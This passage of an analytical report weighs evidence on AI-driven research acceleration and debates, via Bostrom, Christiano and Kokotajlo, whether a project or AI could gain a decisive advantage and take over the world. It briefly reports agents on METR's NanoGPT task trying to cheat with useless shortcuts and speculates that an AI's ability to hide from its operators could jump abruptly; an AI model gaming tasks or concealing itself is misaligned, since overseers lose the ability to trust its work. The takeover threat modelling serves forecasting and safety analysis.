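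Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9 per cent. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than a Claude model from February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, which works out to a gain of about 9 per cent per point, compounded over the 16 points. The researchers think the engineers very likely overestimate their gains. They conclude that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration, though the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

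That conclusion is sensitive to the growth rate of software efficiency. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, so 9 per cent is enough (own arithmetic).

Other evidence suggests a lower r. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's spending on agents rises from about $150 a day in early July to roughly $600 in late August. If research effort now grows much faster than efficiency, r is below 1. It is hard to say how far below, because nobody outside the laboratories knows how much of their research budget goes to AI agents.

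Two of the economists also discuss the result in a note published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. They list several ways an acceleration could fade, but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Does computing power limit the process?

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used a tenth of its research computing power for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If a laboratory suddenly had a million AI researchers but no new chips, they would face long waits to run their experiments.

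The queue matters less if careful thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is well above 1, better researchers can get by with fewer or smaller experiments. If σ is zero, the two are needed in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers, and more of one adds nothing without more of the other.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the first empirical estimates of σ for leading AI developers, and the result depends on the model used. In the baseline model, computing power and labour are strong substitutes, so software could keep accelerating on existing chips. The alternative model accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments. In that model σ is about zero, so more labour would achieve little without a proportional increase in chips. Cunningham and colleagues, who include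 Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, or at least asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff or twice the chips.

Even intermediate values of σ can impose a low ceiling. If σ is 0.5, and thinking and computing start out equally important, an unlimited number of AI researchers on a fixed number of chips would only double research output (own arithmetic). By contrast, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a formula for technology in general that has no ceiling, because ten times as much thinking always gives about five times as much research effort. Its exponent, 0.7, comes from labour's share of research spending, which is an uncertain guide to laboratories where machines do the thinking.

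Training runs may be a bottleneck too. Gundlach and colleagues, whose results Cunningham and colleagues discuss in an appendix, found that software improvements have helped large models much more than small ones. If better algorithms pay off only with more computing power, AI researchers with a fixed number of chips would soon run out of improvements they could use. But developers were building ever larger models, which may be why they found algorithms that suit large ones. With no new chips, they might have looked for different algorithms.

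The need for human work can also slow research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds of progress that the simple model treats as one. Efficiency gains let a laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips, and capability gains let AI take over tasks that only people could do. Research requires every task to be done, so adding AI researchers helps less and less while people still have to do some of the work. An explosion would then depend heavily on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks. The paper's model leaves out limits on computing power, so it can't settle the dispute over them.

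Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks has held up better than his argument about ideas. The bottleneck argument is strongest against an explosion in software alone, but the supply of chips is growing too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that worldwide AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. So even if σ is zero, research could keep growing quickly for as long as the supply of chips does.

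### A performance measure that grows exponentially

Thorstad invited defenders of the singularity hypothesis to find a measure on which AI improves exponentially. METR's time horizons are the best candidate. METR estimates how long skilled people take to do each task in a set, then fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to task length. The 50 per cent time horizon is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. In its *Time Horizon 1.1* update of January 2026, METR put this at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025.

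That is growth of about 5.5-fold a year (own arithmetic). The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, so on this measure performance has kept pace with it. The horizon doubled about every six and a half months over the whole period since 2019, but about every three months from 2024 on. This speedup might be an early sign of self-improvement, or it might be a one-time gain from reinforcement learning, in which case the older rate would return.

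An agent's horizon can lengthen without a proportional increase in its intelligence. An agent that makes a fatal mistake in one step out of a hundred has an even chance of getting through about 69 steps. If it makes a tenth as many mistakes, it has an even chance of getting through about 690. Its horizon is ten times as long because it is more reliable, but it may not have learned to do anything new. Reliability helps anyone trying to automate research, but Thorstad could reasonably say that this is not what Good meant by an intelligence explosion.

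The choice of tasks is another limitation. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that METR concentrates on software engineering because success is easy to define and agents can check their own work. Much research has neither advantage. A 50 per cent success rate is also a low standard for work that nobody will check. METR publishes a second horizon for 80 per cent success, which is always much shorter.

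The longest horizons are unreliable because METR has too few long tasks. Even after the January update, it had only 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. Once a model can do most of these, METR has to guess at what task length its success rate would fall to one half. METR regards any value above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and could only say that Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in March 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. The measure therefore became unreliable for the most capable models just as Anthropic began to report large effects of AI on its own research.

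On the Epoch index, by contrast, scores rise in a straight line as computing power grows exponentially, which is the pattern Thorstad described. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that their condition for self-sustaining acceleration depends on how much additional research a better model can do, not on the choice of scale. Stretching the scale gives the same software improvement more points, but each point then adds proportionally less research effort, so the total effect on research is the same. Thorstad's comparison of intelligence with hardware is therefore much weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than it seemed, even on the scale that best supports it.

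### How much faster research goes at Anthropic

The most direct measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal benchmark results, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

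Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two further problems: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

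Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but it means the public has to rely on METR's judgement.

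A doubled pace does not show that progress now sustains its own acceleration, because a single large boost from AI assistance would also double it, as would a loop that adds less with each round. Cunningham and colleagues' condition also assumes constant staff and chips, but both have been growing.

METR saw no sign of bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further acceleration over the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in this finding, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

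Anthropic's own figures are more dramatic. On its R&D Automation Index, introduced in September 2026, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and people still supervised the work. If the index is treated as a share of working time, the company's AI R&D would go only 1.35 times as fast even if everything Claude led took no time, because people would still lead the other 74 per cent (own arithmetic). Most of the speed-up must therefore come from AI helping people with work they lead themselves, which is also what Anthropic's staff told METR.

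Anthropic's estimates of overall speed were lower than one might expect from the index. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that the system card Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September put the acceleration at 1.5 or more. A later card, for Haiku 5.5, put it at 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could still see one jump, at Mythos, and no lasting change in the rate.

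Individuals' own reports are the weakest evidence. In informal polls in October, employees with access to the best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gives these answers very little weight because people put little effort into them and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

Such large personal gains might add up to so little because AI agents struggle with open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but in both case studies the papers' original authors rejected the results. Two cases are a very small sample, and developers have since released stronger models.

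METR found a similar gap on NanoGPT, a project in which programmers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It asked how much one can usefully spend on an agent before people become the cheaper way to make further progress. The Decoder reports that the limit for the best agents was a few thousand dollars, compared with an estimated $250,000 worth of human effort. The agents mostly adjusted parameters, and several times they tried to cheat with shortcuts that would be useless in practice.

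AI models' research judgement may be improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, in which Claude models released in 2025 beat human researchers' decisions half the time and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time. Anthropic chose the decisions and ran the comparison itself. But if the improvement is real, it eases one of the main bottlenecks that remain once AI can write the code.

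### Do improved systems get better at improving themselves?

Good's argument requires each improved machine to be better at making the next improvement. It is not enough for AI to help its developers. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen (2026) surveys the experiments and concludes that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing new ones. He does not yet find reliably accelerating self-improvement.

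An agent called AIDE² comes close. It ran unattended for eight days and made seven successive improvements to the software around its language model, and the gains carried over to tasks it had not seen. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese overview of the field, notes that nobody has shown the final version to be better than the first at designing further improvements. The underlying model stayed the same, according to Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), so this is one of the quick, narrow loops that Ord expects to run out of improvements early.

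In November 2026, researchers at the University of Illinois and five other American universities reported an experiment in which a model changed its own weights. According to the Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the researchers gave the model its own 27 billion weights, a set of graded answers to practice problems, and a programming workspace without training tools. Its best edit raised its accuracy on new mathematics problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. But every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or damaged themselves, and nobody has replicated the result.

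OpenAI also publishes an "RSI Index", which measures how well a model can take part in AI research, for instance by debugging systems or running experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9 per cent and its predecessor 41.7. Huxiu points out that OpenAI has not published all the tasks or their weights, and that a high score would not show that one round of improvement makes the next one larger.

Peter Bentley, a computer scientist quoted in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, calls the idea of AI generating better and better AI by itself "nonsense", because the AI would also have to improve its training and hardware and test the results in the real world. He is right that no experiment has come close to this. But the acceleration at Anthropic did not require AI to do everything by itself, because people did the parts that it could not.

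### Physical limits and the burden of proof

Measurements since 2024 hardly test Thorstad's argument from physical limits. Software can improve without smaller transistors, but some parts of it have little room for improvement. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, rewriting it can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues think AI will probably be better at improving some parts of model training than others, so progress could come in spurts that end when the parts that have improved least become the limit. Power, money and politics may also limit progress before physics does. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

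Thorstad's demand for strong evidence still applies to claims of the thousandfold gains he set out to refute, but claims of a smaller acceleration now face a lighter burden of proof. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record in general forecasting) whether the growth rate of effective compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 8 per cent. A year later, METR estimated that the pace of progress at one leading company had nearly doubled and that a tripling was at the edge of the plausible range.

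METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for the risks of automated research.

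## How far ahead would the front-runner be?

Bostrom compares how long a takeoff lasts with how far apart competing projects usually are. If the takeoff is over within days or weeks and the runner-up is months behind, the leader will finish before anyone else starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time, and Bostrom doubts that any would be far enough ahead to dominate the rest. A takeoff of months or years could produce either outcome.

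To estimate the usual gap, he looks at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered strategically important.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
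| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

Bostrom calls the lags very approximate, and they depend on what counts as catching up. He dates the Soviet fusion bomb to 1953, but a lag of 36 months fits the more advanced bomb tested in 1955. Still, even the shortest lag is longer than a takeoff of days, which is all the argument requires if takeoff is fast. The table is much less helpful for a takeoff of a year or two, because that is about as long as the lags.

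All six technologies also required new physical infrastructure. Bostrom thinks mathematical discoveries, such as public-key cryptography, may be a closer parallel to AI. British government cryptographers knew two of the most important ideas in public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, and academics found them independently in 1976 and 1978. So a secret lead of several years is possible in pure ideas too, although this one ended once outsiders worked on the same problem.

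Leads have become shorter over the centuries. China once kept a monopoly on silk for more than two thousand years. Bostrom expects globalization and surveillance to shorten leads further, but he doubts that they will disappear, because one project will have better staff or happen on a better idea. Its rivals may need many months to switch to its approach, even if they can watch it closely. A reader of Grace's post asked why a spy with access to the leader's code could not just run it. Another reader answered that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach was losing, and that the code might depend on the leader's hardware. These are good reasons to expect some delay, but it is hard to see why either would cause a delay of years.

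Copying normally helps followers catch up, but Bostrom thinks a large lead may be easier to keep than a small one. A follower who is too far behind may lack the technology on which the leader's latest advances depend, and a strong enough leader can stop leaks or sabotage its competitors. If the front-runner is itself an AI, its parts need not have interests of their own, so it has no disgruntled employees for a rival to bribe or hire. The AI gains this advantage only once it no longer needs its human staff. Wu (2022) objects in a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, that secrecy prevents only copying. Rivals who know the same published science can make the same discovery themselves, and they have time to do so if the leader hits a bottleneck.

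### A takeoff that lasts a year

Bostrom thinks one project could gain a decisive advantage even if a rival's takeoff overlaps with its own. Suppose each project takes nine months to reach the crossover, where the AI's own effort becomes the main source of its improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. If the leader starts six months before the runner-up, it finishes when the runner-up is still three months short of the crossover.

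A large gap does not require a late burst like the one in this example. The gap produced by a six-month lead depends on how much the leader can improve in six months. If capability grew a thousandfold over the year at a steady exponential rate, a project six months ahead would be about 32 times as capable as its rival throughout. If capability grew only fivefold, the leader would be about 2.2 times as capable (own arithmetic in both cases).

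The weak point is the assumption that the lead stays at six months. Grace observes that before the crossover, most of the leader's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. So for nine of the twelve months, the leader depends largely on work that its rivals may also be able to use.

### Why rivals might stay close

Christiano is the most-cited proponent of the view that nobody would get far ahead. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argues that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one, which is easier to build and would transform the economy and military power almost as much. He therefore expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. On this view, the best system arrives when many others are already nearly as good. Christiano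 still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of their debate.

Yudkowsky replies that having nearly all of a technology need not bring even a tenth of its effects. Chimpanzees have most of the machinery of the human brain, yet they have had far less than a tenth of our impact. Christiano answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful, whereas developers will try to make every generation of AI as useful as they can. His answer is convincing for abilities that customers pay for, but less so for an AI's ability to hide from its operators, which could improve abruptly because nobody is trying to improve it step by step.

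Christiano's guest section in Grace's post adds an economic argument. A small group with a new technology usually sells or leases it, because the technology is more useful when more people use it. Unless the technology makes up for the group's size, the group also does research more slowly than the rest of the world, so larger groups overtake it. In a war, selling to an enemy is dangerous, but allies have a reason to share with each other. Christiano expects them to share until at most a handful of competing factions are left.

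Electricity fits this pattern. As *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points out, Thomas Edison became rich, but the balance of power did not change and every developed country now has electricity. The essay asks readers to suppose that AI is no more important than electricity, though, while Bostrom's argument is about a technology that speeds up its own development.

A project could also pull ahead through a single insight that its rivals lack. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Grace quotes, worked in AI for nine years and never saw one reasonable choice of architecture (a system's overall design) do hugely better than another. He thinks getting many details right matters more. His experience dates from long before today's neural networks, so it is only weak evidence about them.

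### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, argued that the premise could hold even if Christiano was right about gradual growth. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) starts from Christiano's forecast that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.

He first argues that a 30-year lead would have been decisive at several points in the industrial era. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he guesses that Germany in 1939 could have beaten the entire world of 1910 about nine times out of ten. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, he reasons, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years should be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common between technology projects, so he puts the chance that some project or AI could take over the world at 30 per cent or more,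 even if AI progress is as gradual as Christiano expects.

Kokotajlo says he is not a historian, and the German example is shaky because the world of 1910 might not have been able to supply enough fuel for the tanks of 1939. A more serious problem is that his examples are great powers, which need a much smaller gain than a company does to dominate the world. Christiano accepts that a major power might pull ahead in this way, but not that a company could.

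The usual objection to Kokotajlo was that no project could innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. He answered with a model in which each project makes discoveries and either publishes them or keeps them secret. Every project can use all the public ideas plus its own private ones, so the project with the most private ideas has more to work with than any other, even if the others together discover far more. This answers the objection as long as the others do not pool their secrets.

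### Ideas and time

In 2021, Kokotajlo withdrew his argument. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means decisive strategic advantage), he explains that he had confused two measures of a lead. One is the number of ideas that the leader has and the runner-up lacks. The other is the clock-time lead, which is how long the runner-up needs to reach the leader's current position.

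Suppose the leader has 100 ideas that nobody else has. If the runner-up gains 100 ideas a year, the leader is a year ahead. If progress then becomes ten times faster for everybody, the runner-up gains 1,000 ideas a year, and having the same 100 extra ideas puts the leader only 1.2 months ahead.

The lead that the front-runner needs has also shrunk, from 30 years to three, because three years at 1,000 ideas a year produces the same 3,000 ideas as 30 years at 100 a year. The front-runner has a thirtieth of the lead it needs both before and after the acceleration, so general acceleration alone doesn't bring anyone closer to a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo originally argued that a project would need a shorter lead, but assumed that its actual lead would stay about the same length.

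That assumption can hold only if each project relies entirely on its own discoveries. Kokotajlo compares this case to two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car is always three seconds behind. Similarly, if a leader has 2,000 ideas and a follower has 1,000, and both totals double every year, they will have 16,000 and 8,000 after three years. The gap will have grown from 1,000 ideas to 8,000, well past the 3,000 in the example above, but the follower will still be exactly one year behind.

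Even then, the leader may not have become more dangerous, because it still has only twice as many ideas as the follower. The leader gets closer to domination every year if domination depends on how many more ideas it has than the follower, but not if domination depends on the ratio. A reader asked Kokotajlo whether the difference was a better measure than the ratio. He replied that it might be, and admitted that his model was rough.

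In Kokotajlo's more realistic case, the leader makes 10 per cent of its new discoveries in-house and gets the rest from public research. He likens public research to a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. Suppose 900 new ideas a year are public, the leader finds 110 of its own, and the runner-up finds 90. A lead of 100 ideas grows to 160 in three years, which is worth about two months (own arithmetic). To stay a full year ahead, the leader would need almost 1,000 private ideas. Kokotajlo concludes that keeping a three-year lead throughout such a takeoff is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one would have been in the twentieth century.

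He thinks that, with the correction, his original post supports nearly the opposite conclusion. Acceleration works more strongly against a decisive advantage the more widely research is spread. But he does not rule out such an advantage, because a gradual takeoff could still be concentrated in one place.

### Keeping discoveries private

A leader that keeps its discoveries to itself gives up the income from selling them. Christiano objects that this income pays for further research, so a project that refuses to trade will soon have less technology than competitors that trade. Fast growth would make the problem worse, because investors who could afford to fund the leading project one year might be too poor the next, compared with everyone who had invested in the boom. Grace suggests that it will usually be obvious from the situation whether to keep a discovery secret. For example, someone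 who had invented writing on their own would have been foolish to keep it secret in the hope of ruling the world.

Kokotajlo points out that AI companies can go for years without a profit. DeepMind, a leading laboratory, had never made one when he wrote in 2019, and was costing its parent company about a billion dollars a year. A government could tax the whole booming economy to pay for a secret project. A company can also sell the use of its AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. This brings in money and protects most of the secret, though customers can still learn something from the AI's answers, and a competitor can use them to train its own model.

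Faster research could help a leader most by leaving less time for leaks and theft. Kokotajlo argues that AI research may become 10 to 100 times faster without spying speeding up nearly as much, because spies still have to recruit people and work their way into organisations. If serious leaks happen at random, once every two years on average, a project has almost no chance of keeping its secrets through 30 years of research. If the same research took three years, the chance would be 22 per cent, and if it took 0.3 years, 86 per cent (own arithmetic). Kokotajlo thinks nobody gained a decisive advantage in the Industrial Revolution because there was so much time for secrets to leak. England tried to stop its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but spies and entrepreneurs, who had decades to do it, smuggled out the plans.

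This has two problems. First, AI might make spying much easier, and Kokotajlo is not confident that it won't. Second, his model assumes that ideas leak separately, whereas a thief who copies a trained model's weights gets the results of thousands of discoveries at once. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still needed four more years to build a bomb, because it had to produce the plutonium. Someone who steals weights needs only enough suitable chips to run them, although improving the model still requires people or machines that understand how the leader built it.

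If the leading companies stopped publishing, the shared wind in Kokotajlo's comparison would weaken. His own scenario for a gradual takeoff begins with them going quiet. Governments could instead make research more open. Lawfare describes *AI 2040*, a policy plan Kokotajlo co-wrote, in which the United States and China make their AI research extremely transparent to prevent a race. That would also make it difficult for either country to build up a long lead in secret.

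### Size, chips and coalitions

Large projects can stay ahead without much secrecy. Kokotajlo's *Review* mentions that talented people and investors prefer to join the leader, that a product with more users may bring in more data, and that big companies often lobby for rules that keep new competitors out. The same advantages exist in other industries, where they have produced many dominant firms but none that rules the world.

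Computing power may matter more, because a project with more chips can run more AI researchers. Kokotajlo and Christiano disagree about how much of it a leader would need. Kokotajlo thinks having more than any other single project could be enough to pull ahead. Christiano replies that a project with more than all the others combined would already account for a large share of the world's spending, and he would call such a project a coalition of states. Kokotajlo is right that the largest project can outpace each rival individually, but Christiano's point matters if the rivals work together.

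Kokotajlo doubts that a coalition of rivals would catch up with the leader. He thinks AI progress depends on a few exceptional people talking face to face, which is harder for organisations to share than ordinary goods. A large coalition also has many members who might leak, so the leader could learn the coalition's secrets more easily than the coalition could learn the leader's. If a coalition did keep its secrets and overtake the leader, Kokotajlo would count it as another project with a decisive advantage. That last reply lets him keep the wording of his claim but makes the claim less important, because a coalition that included most of the world would be much less alarming than a single company or AI.

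Confiscation has a similar effect. If a government seizes the leading project, the company loses its lead, but the government may gain that lead.

### How large a share the leader needs

The premise holds if the leader's private progress creates a decisive gap before leaks, rival discoveries or a general slowdown close it. The table shows how long that takes if the leader starts level with its strongest rival and needs to be 3,000 ideas ahead. The leader's net share is the percentage of the world's new ideas that it finds and keeps secret, minus the same percentage for the rival. The calculations are this report's own.

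| Leader's net share | 100 new ideas a year | 1,000 a year | 10,000 a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 per cent | 300 years | 30 years | 3 years |
| 30 per cent | 100 years | 10 years | 1 year |
| 50 per cent | 60 years | 6 years | 7 months |

If 100 ideas a year represents the pace of progress during the Industrial Revolution, the other two columns represent the low and high ends of Christiano's forecast that progress will be 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo thinks that a company with 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive advantage. The table supports him if progress is 100 times faster. If it is only 10 times faster, the company would have to keep its secrets for a decade, unless its share of the research grew in the meantime.

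Every entry in a row involves the same amount of progress, so a faster pace shortens the wait but does not reduce the number of discoveries the world has to make. With a net share of 30 per cent, the leader gets 3,000 ideas ahead only after the world has found 10,000. Ord thinks progress must eventually level off somewhere. If it does so after 5,000 ideas, the leader ends up 1,500 ahead and never reaches the threshold. A faster pace helps the leader only because spies, legislators and investors may not speed up to match.

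The leader's position is much stronger if only its own research accelerates. Suppose its AI lets it gain 1,000 ideas a year while everyone else stays at 100. After three years and four months it would be 3,000 ideas ahead, and its rivals would need another 30 years to reach the point where it stood then. Good's argument about self-improving machines makes this scenario plausible. The scenario also requires the leader to keep its research AI to itself.

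A smaller private advantage builds a lead far more slowly. A leader that progresses twice as fast as its rivals gains one year of lead per year, and would need 30 years to get 3,000 ideas ahead. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast as before, which is close to double, but this compares the company with its own past. If its competitors have sped up by as much, Anthropic has gained no time on them.

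## How concentrated is AI development now?

A field is multipolar if several actors have comparable power and none can dominate the rest. AI development in December 2026 is multipolar in some respects and concentrated in others. Several companies have models of similar ability, but the leading ones are all American, and Nvidia's chips provide most of the world's AI computing power. Concentration therefore needs to be measured separately for models, companies, states and computing power.

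### How the capabilities index works

No single benchmark can track AI for long, because models soon answer nearly every question correctly and the test stops telling them apart. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by combining dozens of benchmarks. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to the results on each one, which amounts to

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Epoch estimates all these numbers together, so it can compare two models tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models were tested on both.

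Epoch sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Zero has no meaning on this scale, so only differences between scores are informative. The economist DeLong, in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, argues that if the top model's edge over the pack has shrunk from 26 to 6 per cent, AI is no longer a winner-take-all market. He may be right about the market, but a percentage of an index score depends on where Epoch put zero. The top two scores in September 2026, 167 and 165, differed by 1.2 per cent. If Epoch had set every score 100 points lower, they would have differed by 3.1 per cent.

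The lead is better measured in time than in points. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the runner-up's two-point gap in September equals about 1.7 months of progress. The best score has since reached 173, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page.

### Seven weeks at the top

GPT-4 held first place on the index for about a year, from its release in March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The next longest run was that of OpenAI's o1, which lasted a little over three months by Epoch AI's count. By June 2026, first place had changed hands 17 times. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the median leader held it for about seven weeks. Models also fall quickly once others overtake them. GPT-5.2 ranked second when OpenAI released it in December 2025, and by late 2026 it was 44th.

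A developer can keep its lead after its model loses first place, because the new leading model may also be its own. The website Globaia counts only 12 changes of first place between companies in Epoch's data, or about one every three months since GPT-4 lost first place (own arithmetic). Release dates can also mislead. If a rival finished a better model in December and tested it until February, a company that took first place in January was never really ahead.

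Measurement error also produces some of the changes. In Epoch's figures from June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, but both had uncertainty ranges of about 158 to 170, too wide to tell which model was better. So the count of 17 probably overstates how often one developer really overtook another. But errors can only swap models with close scores, so frequent swaps are still evidence of a small gap.

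The table shows recent models from eight developers, using the same June figures. It gives each model's distance from the top score in months, which we calculated at a rate of 14 points a year.

| Developer | Model and release in 2026 | Score | Months behind the top score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro, April | 161.3 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, June | 161.0 | 0.2 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro, February | 155.1 | 5.3 |
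| Meta | Muse Spark, April | 154.6 | 5.8 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max, May | 153.2 | 6.9 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2, June | 152.7 | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, April | 149.7 | 9.9 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta, April | 148.9 | 10.6 |

On these figures, there were two leaders and a group of followers five to eleven months behind, but part of each gap comes from the timing of releases. When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February, it was within half a point of Anthropic's best model. By June it was five months behind the top because others had released new models and Google had not yet replaced it. A company's position on any one day is therefore a poor measure of its lead, and comparing companies over several rounds of releases is better.

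Even a long lead in AI may not be dangerous. With GPT-4, OpenAI had the best model in the world for about a year, but the company was not close to dominating anyone because the model was not capable enough. A year's lead might matter much more with a system that could do most research by itself.

### How quickly open models follow

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run or modify it, even a group with no laboratory of its own. These models therefore limit how far the rest of the world can fall behind.

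In May 2026, Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones since January, with an average gap of 8 points. An earlier Epoch AI analysis had put the lag at three months and 7 points, so the gap may have grown slightly.

The two numbers in each analysis are inconsistent if the frontier moves at a steady 14 points a year, because gaining 8 points would then take almost seven months. This is possibly because they measure different things. The lag in months is the time since a closed model first did as well as today's best open one. The gap in points is the difference between that open model and the best closed model available now, and it can widen overnight when a company releases a much better model. yaroslavvb (2026) points out in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that a lag measured at the level an open model has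 reached is not its distance from the frontier.

The choice of test can affect the measured gap even more. On the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, yaroslavvb finds that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. On Epoch's index, GLM-5.2 scored slightly below Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released seven months before. Neither figure is wrong, but open models that are "three months behind" on one index could easily be seven months behind on another.

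Epoch also warns that developers of open-weight models may tune them more aggressively for benchmarks, which would make the true lag longer than the index suggests.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests of hacking ability. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro do about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months. So followers were catching up in hacking while Epoch's general index showed them keeping pace or falling slightly further behind.

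That trend may not have lasted. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive hacking. One test used 41 flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, and Kimi K3 could not complete the hardest levels. A score from a single point in time can't be converted into a lag in months, so it is hard to say how much of the narrowing AISI found earlier has been reversed.

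### The United States and China

Every model to top Epoch AI's index since 2023 has come from the United States. Epoch estimates that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

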